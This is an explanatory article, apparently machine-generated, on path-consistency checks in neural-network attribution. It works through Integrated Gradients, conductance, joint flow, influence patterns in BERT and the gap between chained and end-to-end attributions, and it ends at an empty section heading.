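# Path-Consistency Checks in Attribution

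## What attribution is, and how it can be measured in parts

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a neural network's result among the inputs or internal parts that contributed to it. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose coefficients are learned from data. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input or internal part contributed to a result the analyst has chosen. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the result might be the score for "fireboat". In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the result might be the score of one candidate for the next word. People use attributions to debug models, to explain predictions (such as which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis), and to trace how information moves through a network.

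To trace an input's contribution, an analyst measures how much the input contributed to an intermediate value inside the network and how much that value contributed to the result, then multiplies the two. The analyst can also measure each input's contribution to the result directly. A path-consistency check does both and compares the answers.

### From coefficients to Integrated Gradients

Attribution is easy for a linear function. If $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, each input contributes its coefficient times its value, and the contributions add up to $y$. Most networks are not linear, so they have no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and multiplying each input by its gradient is a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

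Gradient times input can fail where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and the function has risen from 0 to 1.

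Their remedy begins with a baseline, the reference input against which the analyst measures a contribution. It stands for the absence of anything to explain: a black image, or for text a set of all-zero vectors. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

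$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the result as a single number, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

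The match follows from a property of IG called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the result from baseline to input. Dividing each attribution by that total change gives normalised shares that sum to 1. Completeness also helps to check the arithmetic, because in practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions sum to nearly the total change, and using more points if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

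The attribution still depends on the choice of baseline. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives each input ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different starting points. The survey concludes that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, which seems right, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

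### Two meanings of "path"

The line from baseline to input is an integration path through the space of possible inputs. IG uses a straight line, along which all inputs change together at a constant rate, but other paths are possible. For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, suppose that $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 first and $x_2$ follows. While $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ is still zero, so the product stays at zero and $x_1$ gets no credit. When $x_2$ moves, $x_1$ is already at 1, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. The attribution has changed from (½, ½) to (0, 1), although the function, input and baseline are the same. Any such path gives a complete attribution, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

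The word "path" has another meaning, which comes from drawing the network as a graph. The graph's nodes hold the inputs, some intermediate results, and the output. Modules are the pieces of computation that turn the values at earlier nodes into values at later ones. The analyst chooses how to divide the network into modules, and this division is called the split. For example, an analyst may treat a whole layer as one module or divide it into a dozen. A graph path is a route through the nodes from an input to the output.

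Papers use "path" for both integration paths and graph paths, sometimes within a page of each other. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, define a path as a sequence of adjacent nodes in the computation graph of the language model BERT. In the same background section, they average gradients over a linear path from a baseline to the input. An integration path is a continuous curve that the analyst chooses, and changing it does not change the graph. The number of graph paths is finite and depends on how the model is split into nodes, but it grows quickly with the number of layers. If every intermediate layer has ten nodes and each connects to all the nodes of the next, then an input has ten paths to the output through one such layer, a hundred through two and a thousand through three. For this reason, Lu and colleagues did not rank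 all the paths in BERT and instead searched for the important ones greedily, one node at a time.

### Inside a Transformer layer

BERT, like most language models, is a Transformer, and much of the evidence on path consistency concerns Transformer layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a Transformer's parts in the order the computation runs.

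Each token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the base version of BERT). The first block is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel (twelve per layer in this version). For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text, positive numbers that sum to 1. It does this by comparing a query vector derived from that token with key vectors derived from every token in the text. The head's output for that token is a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. The next step is usually described as stacking the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results. Each head therefore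 adds a separate term, which makes heads natural nodes for a graph.

The second block is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between. It processes each token's vector separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens within the layer.

Each block has a skip connection, a link that adds the block's input directly to its output. A token's vector can therefore travel up through the network with each block only adding to it. A graph of the network should include these links even though they compute nothing. When Lu and colleagues traced the most influential routes through BERT on tests of grammar and sentiment, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the routes they refined to the level of single heads.

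Last, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries in a token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. BERT does this after each addition, and newer models generally do it before each block.

The obvious place to split such a layer is between attention and the MLP, with the heads' outputs as the intermediate nodes. In BERT, one token's vector can then affect another token's vector at the top of the layer by twelve routes, one through each head. A token's vector can also affect the vector at its own position by a thirteenth route, the skip connection.

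### The same contribution, measured twice

Suppose that a network has inputs $x_i$, a row of hidden nodes $h_j$ and an output $y$.

The end-to-end attribution treats everything between $x$ and $y$ as one box. The analyst runs IG (or another complete method) once, from the inputs to the output, and divides each input's attribution by the total change in $y$ to get $c_i$, the share of input $i$.

The composed attribution takes two steps. First the analyst attributes each hidden node to the inputs, which gives $p_{ij}$, the share of input $i$ in the change of node $j$. Then the analyst attributes the output to the hidden nodes, which gives $q_j$, the share of node $j$ in the change of the output. The product $p_{ij}\,q_j$ is the contribution along one graph path, from input $i$ through node $j$ to the output. Summing over the nodes gives the composed share:

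$$\hat{c}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, q_j$$

If the two agree for every input, then $\hat{c}_i = c_i$ throughout. The difference between them is the consistency gap.

For example, let a small linear network have $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$.

For the end-to-end route, substituting the hidden nodes into the last equation gives $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 5, with $x_1$ contributing 2 and $x_2$ contributing 3, so their shares are 0.4 and 0.6.

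To measure attribution in parts, we first trace the changes in $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the inputs. $h_1$ goes from 0 to 2, with half of the change from each input, and $h_2$ goes from 0 to 1, with all of the change from $x_2$. We then attribute the 5 units in $y$ to $h_1$, which contributes 4, and $h_2$, which contributes 1.

| Hidden node | Share from $x_1$ | Share from $x_2$ | Node's share in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
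| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The composed share of $x_1$ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4. For $x_2$ it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. The two routes give the same shares.

The formula multiplies shares, and raw amounts would not do in their place. In the example $x_1$ adds 1 to $h_1$, and $h_1$ adds 4 to $y$. The product of the raw amounts is 4, twice what $x_1$ contributed, because $x_1$ supplied only half of the change in $h_1$ and should get half of the credit for it. Dividing by the change in $h_1$, which is 2, puts this right. (The other way is to multiply rates. $h_1$ rises by 1 per unit of $x_1$ and $y$ by 2 per unit of $h_1$, which gives 2 again.)

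A real Transformer layer outputs a vector for each token, but IG can only attribute a single number. The analyst first has to reduce the vector to one number, a step called scalarisation, for both the hidden nodes and the output.

### Why anyone checks

Many published maps of what happens inside a network are made by chaining local measurements. Attention rollout is the simplest example. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) treat each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another in a single layer. To trace information from the input to a higher layer, they multiply the weights along each path and sum over the paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates this with three tokens and two layers. The first token's vector at the second layer draws on the first input token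 through three paths, one through each token position at the first layer. The sum of the three products is one entry of a matrix product, so the whole calculation can be done by multiplying together one matrix per layer. To account for skip connections, Abnar and Zuidema average each attention matrix with the identity matrix.

Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout, the chained map, with a measurement on the whole network. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, then blanked out each input token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation between these scores and rollout at the top layer averaged 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the top layer's attention weights alone, so chaining clearly helped there. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was 0.54 in this model and 0.13 in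 a second, a compact relative of BERT that classified the sentiment of sentences. Rank correlation is a much weaker test than equal shares, since it requires only that the tokens come out in about the same order. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution with the weights because they depend on many simplifying assumptions.

Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) builds on it, but warns that its use of terms such as "information flow" refers to propagation through the attention weights, not to the exact evolution of the network's internal vectors, which also depends on the value vectors, the normalisation and the MLP.

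Newer maps have much finer nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a language model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute, trace the steps of the computation in this replacement model, and draw the result as an attribution graph. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies the technique to models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and adds up the contributions between internal units to get a single score for each pair of tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses graphs of the same family, in which the direct effect of one node on another is exact within the replacement model but leaves out any influence on the attention weights.

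The local measurements in any of these maps don't by themselves establish that an input mattered to the answer, or that it did so through particular nodes, though a reader will conclude both from a chain of strong links. Each link may be accurate for its own step, but the product of the links is still an inference about the whole. Testing that inference takes one more measurement, the end-to-end attribution. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) ran this test on single layers of BERT. If chaining the links does not reproduce the end-to-end attribution, the map may still be a fair record of each step, but its long routes are not evidence of what the input contributed to the answer.

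## When contributions along paths add up exactly

Some attribution measures are mathematically guaranteed to pass a path-consistency check on any network. The plain gradient is the simplest of them. By the chain rule, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is a sum over the graph paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the local gradients along it.

Suppose a small network has $h_1 = x_1x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $y = h_1h_2$, so that $y = x_1x_2^2$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the end-to-end gradient of $y$ is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 2 with respect to $x_2$. The only path from $x_1$ to $y$ goes through $h_1$, and both local gradients on it are 1. Two paths lead from $x_2$ to $y$, one through each hidden node, and the product of the local gradients is 1 on each. The path products therefore sum to 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which equal the end-to-end gradients.

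This works for any split, coarse or fine, as long as the analyst takes all the local gradients at the same point and the split includes every path. Without the path through $h_2$, the gradient for $x_2$ would be 1 instead of 2.

In a Transformer, the skip connection is the easiest path to leave out. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B, a Transformer that classifies images. They measured the contributions of hidden units inside the MLP, inside the attention heads, and at the end of each layer, where the skip connections have rejoined the rest. Only the units at the end of the layer can account for the whole result, since information can bypass an MLP or a set of heads. Removing an entire MLP or all the attention heads from one layer reduced performance by only about 10%.

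### Joint flow

A gradient describes a single point, while IG averages gradients over the whole line from baseline to input. It is still possible to divide IG among graph paths exactly. The trick is to multiply the local gradients at each point on the line and only then take the average. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced this in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

Write the network as $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the hidden nodes $h_j$ from the input and $G$ computes the output from the hidden nodes. The joint flow of input $i$ through node $j$ is

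$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both gradients taken at the same point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Summing over the hidden nodes gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i$$

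The first step moves the sum inside the integral, and the second applies the chain rule at each point on the line. The result is exactly the end-to-end attribution of input $i$.

Summing over the inputs instead gives the total flow through node $j$, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the node's conductance. Because IG is complete, the conductances of all the nodes in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if every path crosses that layer.

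In the small network above, with baseline $(0, 0)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line, so $h_1 = \alpha^2$ and $h_2 = \alpha$. The product of the local gradients along each of the three paths is $\alpha^2$, which averages to ⅓ over the line. Each input changes by 1, so each path contributes ⅓.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total (IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
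| $x_2$ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Total (conductance) | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

The rows give the end-to-end attributions, the columns give the conductances, and both add up to the change in $y$. This guarantee depends on multiplying before averaging. Suzuki and colleagues average each module separately and multiply afterwards, so a composed attribution can differ from the end-to-end one. Joint flow is therefore a useful reference when the two disagree.

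Conductance can also measure a hidden neuron's importance. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with three simpler scores: the neuron's activation (its output value), the activation times the gradient, and internal influence, which averages the gradient but doesn't account for how much the neuron's value changed. Internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes $-x$ and the output equals the neuron's value. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, and the neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

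Dhamdhere and colleagues then tested the scores on Inception, an image classifier, using 100 images. The units were filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For each image, they removed the ten top-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. The correlation between these drops and the filters' scores was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation. It was highest for activation times gradient, at 0.92, but they discount that figure because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient.

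In a second test, Dhamdhere and colleagues trained new classifiers on a small number of filters chosen by each score. With five filters, accuracy over four sets of image classes was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. So conductance is a good way to pick out important filters, though they don't claim to have proved that their definition is uniquely the best.

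### The curve in the hidden layer

Conductance has a second description, which Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) derived in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. As the input moves along its straight line, the value of each hidden node changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side already appears in the conductance once the sum over inputs moves inside the integral. Substituting gives

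$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This is IG with the hidden layer treated as the input. The integration path is the curve that the hidden values trace while the real input moves in a straight line.

That curve can bend. In the small network it is the parabola $h_1 = h_2^2$, and along it $h_1$ gets ⅔ and $h_2$ gets ⅓. Along a straight line between the same two hidden states, each node would get ½, because $y = h_1h_2$ is symmetric in $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Melander and colleagues describe both options and favour the curve because its scores can be divided further into the part that each input supplied. A straight line in the hidden layer doesn't show which input moved which node.

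A hidden node's value may also rise and then fall on the way from baseline to input, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Suppose a single input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, with $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$, $h_2 = x$ and $y = h_1h_2 + h_2$. The value of $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and returns to 0, yet its conductance is −⅔. The conductance of $h_2$ is 5/3.

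A score of −⅔ may seem strange for a node that ended up unchanged and whose increases never lower $y$. It arises because $h_2$ is small while $h_1$ rises and large while $h_1$ falls, so the fall subtracts more than the rise adds. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, among methods that satisfy completeness and two other standard requirements, only averages over one-directional paths never give a negative score when the output cannot fall. Conductance loses that property in the hidden layer in exchange for scores that match the end-to-end attribution of the inputs.

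### What exactness costs

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their filter-removal test to 100 images because their way of computing conductance, which meant adding several gradient operators to TensorFlow, scaled badly. Shrikumar and colleagues' formula needs only built-in operations. At each step along the line, the program multiplies the output's gradient at a hidden node by the change in that node's value since the previous step, then adds up the results. The running time grows with the number of steps, as it does for ordinary IG.

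On a classifier of handwritten digits, this took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. DeepLIFT, which passes credit back through the network by fixed rules and needs no integral, took 15 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would speed up their program. They did not time the original conductance code, so the speedup over it is inferred from the formula.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of an intervention. In each layer, they reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline values to those values, then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees a match only when all the neurons in a layer are reset. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with 10 steps and 145.7 for DeepLIFT. The gradient times the neuron's change,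 which doesn't satisfy completeness, had an error of 255.3. Conductance adds up exactly, but that didn't improve its predictions on this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the simple gradient to do as well elsewhere. They still see a case for conductance over DeepLIFT, because DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

The fast formula gives only each node's total. A full table of joint flows needs the gradient of every hidden node with respect to every input, at every step. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that this is slow because standard software is built to differentiate one output with respect to many inputs, not many outputs at once. They offer a shortcut for a group of inputs, such as a patch of pixels. From each point on the line, the program moves only the pixels in the patch by a small step and records how every hidden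 neuron responds. As a check, the flow from the patch plus the flow from the remaining pixels should equal each neuron's conductance.

A photograph of two traffic lights, classified by ResNet-152, illustrates this. Removing the 1% of neurons in one layer with the most flow from the right-hand light shifted the attribution to the left-hand light and raised the model's confidence from 0.98 to nearly 1. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance scattered the attribution over the picture and lowered the confidence to 0.94. This is only one picture, but it shows that joint flow can identify neurons tied to a particular part of the input, which a total per neuron cannot do.

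### Influence patterns in BERT

Lu and colleagues took the same idea from one hidden layer to routes through a whole language model. Their unit is a pattern, an ordered list of nodes from an input word to the output. A pattern need not name every node on the way, so it can stand for many graph paths, all those that pass through the listed nodes in order. The influence of a pattern $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{k} \frac{\partial \pi_k(z)}{\partial \pi_{k-1}(z)}\right]$$

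where $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th node on the list and the average runs over points $z$ on the line from baseline to input. Lu and colleagues prove that this one product equals the sum of the influences of all the graph paths in the pattern. At each point $z$, the chain rule collects the paths between two neighbouring nodes on the list into a single gradient. Multiplying these gradients together covers every combination of paths, and averaging comes last. An analyst can therefore get the exact total for millions of paths without listing them. With a single internal node, the measure reduces to conductance.

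Finding the strongest pattern is harder. For gradients at a single point, a fast exact search builds the best long route out of the best short ones. That search fails here because the average of a product can't be computed from the averages of its factors. Lu and colleagues instead use a greedy search that starts with only the input word and the output. It tries every token position at the first layer, keeps the one with the most influence, and moves up a layer. A second pass chooses between the attention heads and the skip connection within each layer.

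A check on 100 words from one of the grammar tasks compared the greedy pattern for each word with 1,000 random ones. The greedy pattern beat almost all of them. This is weak evidence that the search finds the best pattern, because a typical sentence has at least a million paths even at the coarser level, where the nodes are whole token vectors.

The models were small even for 2021. For grammar, Lu and colleagues used a version of BERT with six layers and eight heads per layer, and 1,000 sentences for each of six tasks. Four tasks tested whether the model chose the right verb form ("is" or "are") despite a distracting noun, and two tested whether it chose the right reflexive pronoun. For sentiment, they used the 12-layer base version on 220 short film-review sentences. They attributed the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, using BERT's vector for a masked word as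 the baseline.

On the grammar tasks, the strongest single route for a word, traced through one token vector per layer, carried about 0.3 of that word's influence. When the route was traced through individual attention heads and skip connections, the share fell to between 0.14 and 0.21 for words that favoured the correct answer. For sentiment, the corresponding shares were 0.07 and 0.01. These shares have a clear meaning only because the path influences add up exactly. The remaining 0.7 in the first grammar result is a net figure, so it may include large positive and negative influences that cancel.

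Lu and colleagues then tested whether the model could work with the patterns alone. They kept the nodes on the patterns of words that favoured the correct answer, set every other node to zero, and measured accuracy. For comparison, they repeated the test with the same number of nodes chosen in other ways.

| Nodes kept | Verb after an object clause | Pronoun, number | Pronoun, gender | Sentiment |
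|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Largest attention weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Random nodes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Whole model | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Attention weights did little better than chance. Conductance came close to the full patterns on most tasks, as expected, since the two are related. But the cut-down model beat the whole model on three of these four tasks, by 26 points on pronoun gender. That is reason for suspicion, because the search already used the correct answer and kept routes only for the words that pushed towards it, which removed much of what leads the model into error. The accuracies show that the patterns can carry the right answer, but not that the whole model relies on them.

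The patterns were much less sufficient at the level of single heads, where most of the nodes were skip connections, with accuracy on the verb and pronoun tasks ranging from 0.56 to 0.89. When Lu and colleagues replaced each skip connection on these routes with all the attention heads in the same layer, accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about chance, even though the model kept more nodes. This drop is better evidence that skip connections matter than the number of them among the nodes is.

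### Recent work with hidden-layer attributions

Melander and colleagues used conductance in a 2026 method called CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. For 50,000 images, they computed the contributions of hidden neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 to the top class score, using ten steps along the line. They added up the contributions within each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions). Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on these sums. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a long list of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Here each pattern, or mode, is a set of channels that tend to drive the output together.

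The modes give some control over the classifier. Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 image classes, removing channels chosen by contribution worked better than removing channels chosen by activation. The method also worked on ViT-B, but with weaker effects.

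Computing the contributions for all the images and all 16 layers studied took 4.1 hours, against 1.3 hours for a simpler score based on activation and a normalised gradient. Melander and colleagues also timed the calculation on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters. A 128-token text took about 8 seconds, against 0.7 seconds for the simpler score. They have not yet looked for modes in a language model, so this shows only that the first step, computing the contributions, is fast enough to be practical.

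In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that control verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They first used a form of IG that moves a neuron's activation in a straight line from its value on an altered sentence to its value on the real one. They then switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on a given sentence. This makes the model linear for that sentence, and with a further rule for multiplications, the total attribution is the same at every layer. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten their IG used, and it gave better results in almost all settings. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores.

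RelP gets exact sums by replacing the original model with a linear substitute. Arora and colleagues rightly tested their sets of neurons on the original model, because such a substitute can be perfectly consistent with itself and still approximate that model poorly.

### Exact sums can still mislead

A path-consistency check does not detect the gradient's failure on the flat part of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function has three steps, $a = 1 - x$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $y = 1 - b$. At $x = 2$ the local gradients are −1, 0 and −1, so their product is 0. The end-to-end gradient is also 0, so the consistency gap is zero even though both attributions are wrong.

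With baseline 0, joint flow through the same three steps gives $x$ a credit of 1, as IG does. Joint flow also composes exactly, and here it accounts for the whole change.

Hidden neurons have the same problem. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network that doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. With an input of 1, the hidden neuron has the value 2, which is past the cap, so its activation times gradient is 0. Its conductance is 1, because conductance also includes the earlier part of the line, where the output was still rising.

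Exact composition does not determine the attribution, even among complete methods. In the network $y = x_1x_2^2$, integrating along the straight line gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$. Integrating along the path that moves $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, half of it through $h_1$ and half through $h_2$. The sums over graph paths are exact in both cases, so both attributions would pass a path-consistency check.

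## Why separately measured steps can disagree with the whole

Chaining separate measurements, unlike joint flow, multiplies results that are already averages. A product of averages generally differs from an average of products, so the composed attribution can differ from the end-to-end one even when both runs of IG are exact.

The underlying fact is that the chain rule fails in general for "discrete gradients", which divide a large change in output by a large change in input, as Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) note. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) also write, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that the rule "does not hold in general for average gradients". Neither remark comes with a formula for the error. The formula below is derived from the definitions of IG and the composed attribution and is not a published result.

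### The size of the gap

Write the network as $F(x) = G(H(x))$, as before. Two gradients matter:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}$$

Call the curve that the hidden values trace from $H(x')$ to $H(x)$ the carried-forward curve, and let a bar stand for an average over the input's line from $x'$ to $x$. The end-to-end attribution of input $i$ is then

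$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_j \overline{g_j\, r_{ij}}$$

For the composed attribution, IG on the first module credits input $i$ with $(x_i - x'_i)\,\overline{r_{ij}}$ of the change in node $j$. IG on the second module moves the hidden values in a straight line, and credits node $j$ with its own change times $\tilde g_j$, the average of $g_j$ on that straight line. Input $i$'s share of node $j$ has the node's change in the denominator, so the change cancels:

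$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_j \overline{r_{ij}}\;\tilde g_j$$

(This form also works for a node that ends where it started, when computing a share would mean dividing by zero.)

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Subtracting the composed attribution from the end-to-end one therefore gives

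$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_j \Big[\operatorname{Cov}(g_j, r_{ij}) + \overline{r_{ij}}\,\big(\overline{g_j} - \tilde g_j\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is positive when input $i$ moves node $j$ fastest at the points where the output is most sensitive to that node. Measuring the steps separately misses this overlap. The other term appears because the second run of IG averages $g_j$ over a straight line, while the hidden values followed the carried-forward curve.

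The formula assumes that each node is a single number and that the second module's baseline is $H(x')$. Nodes in a Transformer are usually vectors, and reducing them to scalars can add a further discrepancy.

### A quadratic example

Let $h = x_1 + x_2^2$ and $y = h^2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 4.

On the line, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so $h = \alpha + \alpha^2$. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is $2h = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2$. The gradient of $h$ is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and $2\alpha$ with respect to $x_2$. The end-to-end attributions are

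$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (2\alpha + 2\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{5}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha\,(2\alpha + 2\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{7}{3}$$

Measured separately, each input raises $h$ by 1, so the two inputs contribute equally to it. The only hidden node is $h$, so it gets all 4 units of the change in $y$. Each input gets half of that, so the composed attribution is $(2, 2)$.

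| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end attribution | 5/3 | 7/3 |
| Composed attribution | 2 | 2 |
| Gap | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Part of the gap from the covariance | 0 | +2/3 |
| Part of the gap from the curve | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| End-to-end share | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Composed share | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The covariance is zero for $x_1$, since $x_1$ raises $h$ at a constant rate. For $x_2$ it is 7/3 − 1 × 5/3 = 2/3. $x_2$ makes only a quarter of its contribution to $h$ in the first half of the line and the rest in the second half, where $h$ is larger and $h^2$ is steeper, so it receives extra credit in the end-to-end measurement.

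The curve term is the same for both inputs. With one hidden node, the curve cannot bend sideways, but $h$ still moves at an uneven speed. Halfway along the line, it has reached only ¾ instead of 1. The average gradient of $y$ is therefore 5/3 on the carried-forward curve, compared with 2 when $h$ rises steadily. This difference of −1/3 applies to each input.

The two gaps must cancel when the baselines match, because both attributions are complete and so add up to the same total, here 4. Checking the sum therefore cannot reveal the error. Completeness also means that a network with only one input has no gap, because that input gets the whole change by either route.

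### Modules that compose exactly

The gap is zero if either module is linear, with or without a constant added. When $G$ is linear, $g_j$ is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and its average is the same on any path. When $H$ is linear, $r_{ij}$ is constant and the hidden values move in a straight line at a constant speed. In either case, both terms are zero however nonlinear the other module is.

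A first module made of ReLU layers without biases (added constants) also composes exactly from a zero baseline. Halving its input halves its output, so its gradients are constant along the line from zero. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use the same property to save time when attributing each layer's values to the layer before. Where the function between the two layers is ReLU, they evaluate the gradient once, at the real activation, instead of averaging it. They do the same for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and find that this is still a good approximation.

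Multiplication between inputs breaks the property. In attention without biases, for example, halving every token vector halves the values but cuts the query–key products to a quarter, which also changes the attention weights. Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepLIFT, which chains an average gradient for each nonlinear step. It usually approximated IG well, especially in simple models, but diverged from it in recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another.

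For smooth modules, the gap also depends heavily on the distance between baseline and input, and over short distances it shrinks roughly with the cube of that distance. In the quadratic example, moving the baseline halfway to the input, to (½, ½), cuts the gap from 1/3 to 1/24, exactly an eighth of its original size. The shares then differ by about 0.012 instead of 0.083. A nearby baseline makes chaining safer, but the attribution then explains a smaller change, so a smaller gap alone isn't enough reason to choose one.

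### The hidden baseline

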